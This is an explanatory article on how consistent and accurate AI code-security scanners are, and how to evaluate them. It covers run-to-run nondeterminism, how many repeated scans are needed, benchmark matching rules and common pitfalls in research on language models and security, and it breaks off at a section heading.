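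Contrast Security ran one AI scanner three times and reports that the scanner reproduced only 17% of its own findings. It also reports that three scanners agreed on only 5% of findings in the same codebase. Those scanners used different approaches, the simplest being Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic security checks, so the 5% can't be attributed to the models alone. Contrast Security sells tools that monitor applications while they run, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI scanners are unreliable.

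The 17% is the more important figure for judging the 5%. If both are shares of a combined list from three scans, we could expect even three identical scanners to agree on only about 17% of the findings. The 5% therefore still suggests some real difference between the scanners, but much less than it would if each scanner gave the same findings every time.

Low repeatability is also expensive. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) gives Contrast's estimate that scanning a two-million-line codebase cost about $315, while triaging the findings cost about $128,000. If most findings in the next scan are new, a team will have to pay much of the triage cost again, even if the code hasn't changed.

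Models can agree much more closely when they have a narrower task. In the BugStone experiment, one run of GPT-5 mini included 78% of the places that the larger GPT-5.5 flagged, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini together included 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and two other OpenAI models flagged. Switching between these OpenAI models therefore changed the findings little more than running the same model again. Models from other companies flagged far fewer places. Of the same 8,115 places, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 36, compared with about 134 for GPT-5 mini.

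BugStone also told each model exactly where to look. In open-ended scans like Echo's, some of the disagreement may arise because the models focus on different parts of the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* found that when models had to examine whole files, Claude Opus succeeded on the tasks that Qwen 3.6 failed, and vice versa. SRLabs' *beyond fable* compared four models by which of 53 categories of vulnerability they found, and again no model found them all. Two models can find the same category without finding any of the same flaws, so agreement on individual flaws could well have been lower.

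Galea Curmi and Wilde's harness study found much more overlap between models than Echo did. Only 38 of its 265 confirmed vulnerabilities (14%) were found by just one model, compared with 83% of Echo's issues. But the harness study ran 48 scans across 24 combinations, which gave each vulnerability many more chances to be found by a second model. Even its best combination, GLM-5.3, found only 160 of the 265 in two runs.

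## Why do repeated scans differ, and how many are enough?

Repeated scans differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, and small differences early in a scan change which code the model reads later. Setting the model's temperature to zero removes only part of this variation. No fixed number of scans is enough for every flaw. If one scan has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, five to seven scans will find it about 95% of the time. If the chance is 1%, reaching 95% takes about 300 scans.

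### Randomness in the model and on the server

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probabilities depend on the temperature $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

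A low temperature above zero does little to make a long scan repeatable, because the scan involves thousands of random draws. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on penetration testing with language models, makes this point after two customers repeated a scan of unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If the probability that each draw comes out the same in two runs is at most $q$, the probability that all $L$ draws match is at most $q^L$. When $q$ is 99.9%, the limit is 37% for 1,000 draws and 0.005% for 10,000.

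The paper recommends using ordinary code instead of the model to make decisions where possible. Code can remove duplicate findings, sort them and look up their severity in a fixed table. This makes the reports more alike even when the runs differ, though it can't restore a flaw that one run missed.

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced this mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of addition, which shifts the token scores slightly. If the top two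 tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks.

The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. However, in a test with a smaller model, the better of two fixed versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. People who run their own models can accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to apply the fix.

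### Models that change without notice

Two scans may also use different models under the same name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages.

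The researchers found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the changes, although most of the monitored endpoints seem to have served such models. Of four providers asked about earlier changes, two would not give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could change a scan's results.

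A fault at the model provider can make scans differ and be mistaken for ordinary randomness. In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported worse and less consistent answers. This looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on September 17. A team that scanned its code with Claude in early September and again in October might therefore have gotten different results because of Anthropic's repairs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests as an example of how such faults disrupt software that depends on a model.

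Over a year, the changes can be larger. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models for bias in simulated investment decisions, a very different task from finding vulnerabilities. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name but behaved significantly differently. Facchini proposes that every response include the exact version of the model that produced it, which would also help people compare old and new scans.

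### Early choices and lost details

A difference of one word can lead an agent to run a different scan, because each action determines what it reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks that involved fixing reported software bugs. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, DeepSWE, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero.

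In one example, an agent attempted the same task twice at temperature zero: changing how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. In a vulnerability scan, a similar difference could determine whether the agent opens the file containing the flaw.

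Long scans add another source of variation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent gets close to the limit, its harness usually compacts the history, which means it has the model summarise the work so far, discards the full history and continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of models' summaries become harder to predict as the history grows. The agent may have to rediscover what the summary left out.

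How much this loss matters depends on whether the information exists elsewhere. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early compaction began on long programming and research tasks. The timing made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, probably because the agents could reread their files. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 38% on one benchmark with early compaction and about 60% with later compaction.

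The agents had more trouble keeping track of their instructions. One benchmark gave them three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and the tenth about two. A vulnerability scanner can likewise reopen source files, but it could lose an instruction to ignore test code, or its earlier conclusion that a caller already checks an input's length. Salle and colleagues did not test vulnerability scanners, so the effect on findings is unknown.

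### What temperature zero removes

Of the five sources of variation, temperature zero fully removes only the random choice of tokens:

| Source of variation | Effect of temperature zero |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Removed |
| Batch size on the server | Remains |
| Changes to the model or its servers | Remains |
| An agent's early choices | Starts later, but small differences still grow |
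| Summaries of a long scan | Remains if the runs have already diverged, and details still get lost |

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, success rates varied at least as much between runs at temperature zero as at the models' usual settings. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE's success rate with one harness, from 31% of tasks to 20%, though another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at both settings. Some models don't accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's o4-mini did not when Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested it for *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*.

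### How many runs does it take to find a flaw?

If each run finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, all $k$ runs miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table gives this chance for several values of $p$:

| Chance per run | Found within 4 runs | Found within 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
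|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 68% | 94% | 11 |
| 8% | 28% | 57% | 36 |
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 299 |

The 8% row corresponds to Heelan's experiment, in which o3 found a known kernel flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Even after 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15% per run, so a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once could require as few as 19 runs or as many as 84.

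With real code, the user doesn't know $p$ and often has only a series of empty reports. Ten empty runs do not rule out a flaw that the tool finds fairly often. To see how often, set the chance of ten misses to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A tool that finds a given flaw in more than 26% of runs would miss it ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, ten empty runs rule out only flaws that the tool would find in more than about 26% of runs. Thirty empty runs lower that limit to about 10%, and 100 lower it to about 3%, but no number of runs can rule out a flaw the tool cannot find.

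### Runs that fail together

These calculations are too optimistic if they use an average detection rate when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of finding each flaw in the easier half of a project's flaws, and a 30% chance for each flaw in the harder half. The average is 50%, which suggests that four runs would all miss a flaw about 6% of the time. But four runs would miss 0.8% of the easier flaws and 24% of the harder ones, which is about 12% of all flaws, nearly all of them from the harder half.

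The beta-binomial model extends this example to a continuous range of detection rates. It has a mean rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, where a smaller $\kappa$ means that the rates are more spread out. The chance that all $k$ runs miss is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\kappa(1-\mu)+i}{\kappa+i}$$

With a mean of 0.5 and $\kappa = 6.8$, the chance that four runs all miss is

$$\frac{3.4}{6.8}\times\frac{4.4}{7.8}\times\frac{5.4}{8.8}\times\frac{6.4}{9.8}\approx 0.11$$

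The first run misses the flaw half the time. Each miss makes it more likely that the flaw is hard to find, so the chance of another miss rises to 56%, then 61%, then 65%. The chance that all four runs miss is therefore 11%, compared with 6% for independent runs at a fixed rate of 50%. Reaching a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes seven runs instead of five.

A tool finds some flaws in nearly every run and others in almost none, so results such as zero or ten hits in ten runs are more common than they would be if runs were independent and had the same chance of a hit. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

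The effect is much larger when the average detection rate is low. With a mean of 8% and the same $\kappa$, a 95% chance of detection would take roughly 1,500 runs instead of 36, because many of these flaws would have a detection rate close to zero. This figure is only illustrative, since $\kappa$ may well differ for rarely found flaws.

The value of 6.8 comes from Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They tested 50 models on 50 CVEs, running each model ten times on each CVE, for 25,000 trials. They deliberately chose CVEs that models found in some runs and missed in others, so the results describe erratic detection but don't measure how common it is in ordinary code.

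Repeated runs also can't make up for a small set of test cases. Zhou and colleagues had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. For a typical model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error on its score by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that if every repeat gives the same answer, the extra runs add no evidence, but a statistical test that counts them as separate cases will show increasing certainty. Ten scans of five known flaws are therefore not equivalent to one scan of 50 known flaws.

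### More runs or more models?

If one model keeps missing the same flaws, running a different model may work better than running the same one again. Two studies support this, but both come from AISLE, which sells an AI scanner.

In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, the best model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 CVEs per run. The researchers calculated the cost of scanning often enough to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. It was $41 with the best model alone and less than $1 with a mix of cheap models. These costs leave out the time needed to check false reports, and a mix of cheap models could well produce more of them.

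*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models, all in the same harness, on 95 CVEs that AISLE's own scanner had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model made four passes over every CVE, both with and without an AI-written briefing about the code. A finding counted only if it matched the CVE's code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. GPT-5.6 terra, a larger model, judged whether findings matched, and no human audited those judgments.

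On average, one pass found 68% of the CVEs that the same model found in four. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs in four passes, while one pass from each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 CVEs. This gain is small, and the researchers selected the four models after seeing the results, but the other three were individually weaker than GPT-5.6 luna. The difference in cost was larger. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

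Adding more models also has limits. With the briefing, all ten models together found 84 CVEs in 40 passes and missed 11, nine of which were in C programs. The researchers suggest that the evidence for flaws in C code more often lies outside the files the model sees.

HoF-Bench makes the search easier than it would be in practice, because it points the scanner to one to seven files, always including the main vulnerable one. On a whole project, a scanner might not open the right file. The CVEs are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. The case for mixing models has support from outside AISLE, though, because Galea Curmi and Wilde also conclude from their harness study that broad coverage requires several models.

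Extra triage helped much less than extra passes. In the AISLE harness, a model reviewed each finding up to three times before an "arbiter" made the final decision. Across all 1,900 combinations of model, CVE and briefing condition, the full process led to 1,007 successful detections, compared with an estimated 974 after a single review. The repeated reviews accounted for most of the scanning cost. The full process also rejected some findings that a shorter one would have kept, and of the 645 that the researchers examined, 70 had correctly identified the CVE.

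### Keep every finding, or take a vote?

After several runs, the user has to combine the lists of findings. The union keeps every finding that appears in at least one run, while a majority vote keeps only those that appear in more than half. The formulas above describe the union, which is better for finding rare flaws but also collects more false reports. A false report with an 8% chance of appearing in each run has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs.

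A made-up example shows the tradeoff. A project has 20 real flaws, ten easy and ten hard. The scanner can also produce 100 stray false reports, which come and go, and five persistent ones, which appear every time. The table gives the average number reported after one run or five independent runs:

| Reports | Chance per run | One run | Union of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy flaws | 70% | 7 | 10 | 8.4 |
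| 10 hard flaws | 10% | 1 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 stray false reports | 10% | 10 | 41 | 0.9 |
| 5 persistent false reports | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Recall** | | **40%** | **70%** | **42%** |
| **Precision** | | **35%** | **23%** | **59%** |

Compared with one run, the union finds about six more real flaws but adds 31 false reports. The vote removes nearly all the stray false reports, but also the hard-to-find flaws. Neither method removes persistent false reports, such as the impossible SQL injection that all 25 model runs reported in Snyk's benchmark.

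In the same benchmark, 161 findings didn't match the answer key used by Tal and colleagues, and only 57 of those appeared in at least three of the five runs. A majority vote would have discarded the other 104, though nobody can tell how many of them were false. A vote would also almost certainly have discarded Heelan's kernel flaw, which was real.

The combined findings from repeated scans also take time to check. Over four passes, HoF-Bench's scanner produced 3.4 distinct findings for every CVE it found, or 4.1 with the briefing. The researchers did not check the findings that matched no CVE, some of which may be real. This workload seems manageable, but the ratio would probably be higher across a whole project. In this test, the scanner could report at most five findings per pass and looked only at files chosen because of a known flaw.

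### When variation is useful

Variation matters less when the results can be checked easily and reliably. In a reply to a comment on his post, Heelan compared language models to fuzzers, which also try many inputs that reveal no bugs. He wrote that it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify it.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tasks, automated tests showed whether each repair worked. With one harness, DeepSWE solved 34% of the tasks in an average run, 53% at least once in five runs, and 16% in all five. A user who could test every attempt would benefit from this variation, but one who needed the same result every time would consider it a serious weakness.

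Heelan had no automatic check for his kernel reports. He did not notice that some of them suggested a better repair than his own until he went back through the results after finding the second flaw. There were so many false reports that he doubted he would otherwise have read each one carefully enough to notice.

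## How should a tool's accuracy and stability be measured?

To measure a scanner's accuracy and stability, evaluators choose software for it to scan, list the flaws in that software, match the scanner's findings to the list, repeat the scans and report the results. A choice at any of these steps can change the score as much as switching scanners would. For example, a stricter matching rule can halve a scanner's precision and recall even if its findings stay the same.

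### Planted flaws, past CVEs or live code?

Evaluators can plant flaws in test programs, use old versions of real software with known CVEs, or scan software in its current state.

Testers who plant flaws in code know what there is to find, and they can add safe code to count false alarms. But planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that 26 had used LAVA-M, a set of programs with artificial bugs that fuzzers find easily and that don't correspond to real ones. For tools that use language models, *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that the best-known test sets for static analysers, Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, may be in the models' training data.

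When past CVEs are used to test a tool, the listed flaws are nearly always real, but the answer key covers only flaws that someone has already reported, so a correct finding about any other flaw counts as false. The model's training data may also have included information about the CVE and its fix.

No one has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in live code, so testing on it can measure a tool's precision but not its recall. Testing on both known vulnerabilities and live code, as Li and colleagues did, is probably the best approach available, although it measures precision and recall on different code.

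### RealVuln: 676 flaws in 26 small applications

In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python web applications built to be vulnerable, for teaching or hacking competitions. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 "traps", pieces of safe code that look dangerous, by hand. In one trap, a login function passes a visitor's text to a database library. The code looks vulnerable to SQL injection, but the library keeps the text separate from the SQL command.

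A finding counts as correct if it gives the right file, an accepted type of weakness and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. A finding that matches a trap or nothing counts as false. The table shows nine of the 15 scanners.

| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised | 39% | 81% | 52% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 79% | 50% | 61% | 52% |
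| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 77% | 49% | 60% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 79% | 46% | 58% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General model | 93% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| Semgrep | Rules | 21% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Snyk Code | Rules | 28% | 17% | 21% | 17% |
| GitHub's SecLab agent | Specialised | 61% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| SonarQube | Rules | 61% | 7% | 12% | 7% |

Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, which makes the top-ranked scanner. They disclose this, and they published their labels, scoring code and every scanner's output so that others can check the results.

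They rank the scanners by F3, a version of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

They argue that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false report only takes up an analyst's time. That is true of a single false report, but a tool can make a great many of them and still get a high F3 score. A tool that found every flaw but was wrong in 80% of its reports would score 71%, far above Claude Sonnet 4.6. The precision and recall figures imply that Kolega.Dev found about 210 more real vulnerabilities than Sonnet did and made about 770 more false reports.

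Kolega.Dev drops to sixth place on F1, behind five general-purpose models. Pellew and Raza's figures support their conclusion that general models beat rule-based tools on both scores, but not their conclusion that specialised scanners beat general models on both. The other specialised scanner, GitHub's, came below Semgrep and Snyk on both scores because it examines only three to five kinds of threat per project.

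The precision figures would be much lower on ordinary software. The applications contain about 20,000 lines in total, with one vulnerability for every 30 lines. At that density, much of the code could be within ten lines of a labelled flaw, so a finding of the right type might match a flaw partly by chance. The applications are also public, and Pellew and Raza think at least some were probably in the models' training data.

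Some scans failed altogether, and the benchmark counts every flaw in those applications as missed. Claude Opus 4.6 finished scanning only 19 of the 26 applications, so its recall partly measures how often it completed a scan. This scoring seems fair to a buyer, who gets nothing from a failed scan, but it makes recall a weaker measure of how well the model reads code.

Hasan's later post about the same benchmark, *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, ranks newer scanners by recall alone, so a tool could top the ranking by flagging everything. Kolega's product leads with 95%, and GPT-5.5 is next with 58%.

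### When does a finding match a known flaw?

Suppose a web application has four known flaws: path traversals in its download and upload pages, an SQL injection in its search page, and a missing permission check in its admin page. A scanner makes three reports. The first correctly describes the path traversal in the download page. The second describes an SQL injection but places it in the login page, which is a different file. The third describes cross-site scripting in the profile page.

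| Two descriptions match if they share | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | 2 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Place and cause | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Matching by type gives the scanner credit for the SQL injection, although a developer who followed the report would search the wrong file. Matching by place and cause removes that credit and halves both scores. AISLE's HoF-Bench used a strict rule like this.

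Both rows also use one-to-one matching, so each report can match at most one flaw and each flaw at most one report. Without that limit, the single path traversal report would count for both path traversals when matching by type, and recall would rise to 3/4.

The cross-site scripting report is false only if the list of flaws is complete. If a reviewer checks the profile page and finds that the flaw is real, the application has five known flaws, and under the stricter rule precision becomes 2/3 and recall 2/5.

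A program can match findings to known flaws by file and line number, but it will reject a correct finding that describes the flaw from the other end of the data's path. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, use a language model as the judge instead. Most of them work for Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing. The judge compares each finding with each known flaw and lists every plausible match, even if the wording differs.

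An algorithm then picks as many one-to-one pairs as possible from those plausible matches. For example, report A might describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, while report B can only describe flaw 1. Pairing A with flaw 1 would leave B without a match, so the algorithm pairs A with flaw 2 and B with flaw 1. If several reports describe the same flaw, one counts as a success and the rest as duplicates.

This rule favours vague reports, because a report that could describe several flaws gets credit for whichever one is left over. The results also depend on how accurate the judge is. Conde and colleagues tested several models on 50 findings that security researchers had already sorted into 25 true and 25 false. The model they chose, GPT 5.4 Mini, made about one mistake per pass, labelling a true finding as a duplicate. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used selected findings.

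They also recommend that experts regularly review the unmatched findings, add any real flaws to the list and score all the tools again. Their own list has 108 vulnerabilities in three applications. One of the applications was a hacking challenge with a single pass-or-fail goal, yet it contained 20 vulnerabilities. Reviewers should check unmatched findings from every tool, because a list expanded using only one tool's findings will favour that tool.

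Evaluators can rescore old scans only if they have kept the output. The payments company Block stores the results of every scan in its in-house benchmark so that it can rescore them against a corrected answer key without running new scans.

### What fuzzing research learned about repeated trials

Fuzzers change their inputs at random, so fuzzing researchers had to deal with varying results long before language models. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers did not report the number of runs per fuzzer, which was probably one.

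"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" compared the standard fuzzer AFL with a newer version, AFLFast. On a program called nm, one AFL run found about 1,200 inputs that caused a crash, while one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single runs had ranked the two fuzzers in the wrong order.

Even a difference between medians can be due to chance. On the program gif2png, AFLFast had a median of 51 crashes and AFL had 39, but after 30 runs each the difference was not statistically significant. Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs together and checks whether one tool's runs tend to be higher. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%.

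With only three runs per tool, this test can never give a significant result. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three. In two of them, every run of one tool beats every run of the other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%$$

With five runs per tool, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and more if the tools perform similarly. They also prefer permutation or bootstrap tests, which repeatedly reshuffle or resample the results, but a two-sided permutation test on three runs per tool still can't give a p-value below 10%. Of the 150 papers they reviewed, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

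Ten runs of an AI agent on several large applications can be very expensive. Conde and colleagues ran each tool three times and used Welch's t-test, which can give a significant result with three runs but assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve. They also reported Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. Two agents using the same Claude model, PentAGI and Strix, differed by 12% in F1. The p-value was just over 5%, but $d$ was 2.2, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Conde and colleagues take this as a sign of a real difference that three runs were too few to confirm. They may be right, but a $d$ calculated from three runs is very uncertain, and a few more runs would provide better evidence than a second statistic.

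They also scored the combined findings of all three runs, which matters to users who scan the same software repeatedly. Combining runs nearly doubled recall for Strix with Claude, and it stayed fairly precise. PentAGI with Claude accumulated so many false reports that its combined F1 was below its single-run average on two of the three applications.

Fuzzing research also shows why evaluators should count flaws rather than crashes. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments, AFL's own rule classed 57,142 crashes as unique, but nine fixes stopped them all. Counting CVEs is unreliable too. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43%. Maintainers had ignored another 20%, 11% were invalid, and the details of the rest were still private.

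Some standards for evaluating fuzzers don't suit language models. Researchers can rerun an old fuzzer years later, but a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. Conde and colleagues therefore advise running the tools being compared at the same time. Fuzzing papers usually give each tool the same number of hours, but an equal budget in money or tokens makes more sense for language models. Fuzzing standards also offer little guidance on false reports, which are much less of a problem for fuzzers.

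### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In a study presented in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows*, examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen of the papers were about detecting vulnerabilities. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls:

| Pitfall | Meaning | Clearly present | Including partly or probably present |
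|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model | 53 | 62 |
| Data leakage | The model may have trained on the test data | 15 | 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper applies results from one model to others | 14 | 34 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, which sees only part of it | 14 | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One prompt serves every model, or the prompt is too vague | 13 | 23 |
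| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checked training data from the internet for tampering | 3 | 20 |
| Label inaccuracy | A model labelled the data and nobody checked the labels | 8 | 15 |
| Model collapse | The model trained on other models' output | 10 | At least 10 |

Every paper reviewed had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 16% of the pitfalls found in them. Some of the judgements about pitfalls are subjective, and agreement between reviewers was only moderate.

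Data leakage, also called contamination, is the hardest to rule out because companies rarely publish their training data. Evertz and colleagues measured its effect by training a small model, CodeT5+, on three vulnerability datasets. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 8 to 11 percentage points. This was an extreme form of leakage because the model was trained on the test functions and their labels ten times. A large model whose training data included a CVE description only once would probably gain less.

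Evertz and colleagues also looked for memorisation in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the first halves of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from the PrimeVul dataset, and no model could complete any of them. They call this strong evidence against leakage, but it is weaker than that because a model may remember that a function had a certain flaw without being able to recite its code. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing tests, argues that old fixes are very likely to be in training data because developers of coding models usually include recent copies of public projects.

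Another check is to compare a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training data ends. If memorisation were inflating the scores, they should drop on the newer flaws. Szolnoki and Antal (2026) did this in *JavaVulBench* with eight language models on 200 Java functions. Six models did better on the newer flaws than on the full set, one did the same and one did slightly worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, F1 was 48% on the newer flaws and 44% overall. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and the newer flaws may have been easier.

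The date check also makes models harder to compare, because each has a different training cutoff. In *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark with 291 vulnerabilities, the check ruled out memorisation for between 94 and 219 of them, depending on the model. A fair comparison should use only the vulnerabilities that are new to every model.

The wording of a prompt can affect a comparison even if every tool gets the same prompt. Pellew and Raza used one prompt for all their general models so that differences would reflect the models rather than the wording. But Evertz and colleagues consider a single fixed prompt a pitfall because it may suit some models better than others. Trying several prompts and reporting the range of scores would address both concerns.

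Improving the prompt given to the baseline models can greatly reduce a tool's measured advantage. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares the company's own AI scanner with Claude Opus and GPT models that received only a prompt. The scanner at first found seven to eight times as many real vulnerabilities as the models did. After Semgrep improved the prompt, the models' recall roughly doubled and the scanner's advantage fell to 3.5 times.

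The most common pitfall was model ambiguity, meaning that a paper didn't identify the exact model it used, and no paper discussed it. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hateful tweets that had named its model only as "GPT-4". Three models that fit that name, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful tweets. Because these are separate releases, the experiment shows the danger of a vague name more than the effect of small updates. A comparison of two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence about updates. Attacks designed to extract a secret from the model succeeded 5% of the time against one version and 16% against the other. Neither task involved finding vulnerabilities, so the effect on scanners could be much larger or smaller.

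Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could take in no more than 512 tokens, but 49% of the vulnerable functions across the three vulnerability datasets were longer than that. Those models could have missed flaws in the code that was cut off. This problem matters less now that models can take in much more text.

### What should a report state?

These problems are much easier to spot if the evaluator publishes enough detail. A report should give at least:

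- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the scans
- the full prompt, and how much effort went into tuning it for each tool
- the harness and its settings, including limits on time and spending
- the number of runs, with failed runs included, and the results of each run as well as the combined results
- the rule for matching findings to known flaws, and how often its decisions agreed with a human's
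- an interval around each score
- the number of findings that matched nothing, and how many of them someone reviewed
- the cost per real finding.

The interval matters because many test sets are small. If a tool finds 12 of 20 known flaws, its recall is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If it finds 120 of 200, the recall is the same but the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. Both intervals are calculated as if the flaws were independent, so they are too narrow if many of the flaws come from the same project or resemble each other.

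Cost per real finding is more useful than cost per scan, because a cheap scan may find nothing. Semgrep reports a cost per real finding of $0.62 for its own scanner, $0.77 for Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt, and $72.55 for Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner built on the same model. The three had similar precision, at 69%, 71% and 64%. Semgrep's scanner had a recall of 44%, compared with about 12% for each of the others. Semgrep also lists consistency between runs as one of its four measures, but its results table has no figures for it.

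These costs leave out the time that people spend checking reports. If a scan costs $C$ in total and finds $N$ real flaws with precision $P$, and each report costs $r$ to check, the full cost per real finding is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \frac{r}{P}$$

If checking each report costs $20, this comes to about $29.44 for Semgrep's scanner and $28.78 for Claude Opus with a prompt. The small price advantage disappears because checking costs far more than scanning. Semgrep's scanner still finds 3.5 times as many flaws.

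## How can running the program confirm a finding?

Running the program can confirm a finding by producing an effect that the software should not allow, such as a memory error or the disclosure of a protected file. A model that has misread the code can still argue convincingly that a flaw exists, but it can't produce the effect by argument alone. A test that produces no such effect is much weaker evidence against the finding, because the tester may have sent the wrong input, set up the software badly or watched for the wrong effect.

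### From an effect to a verdict

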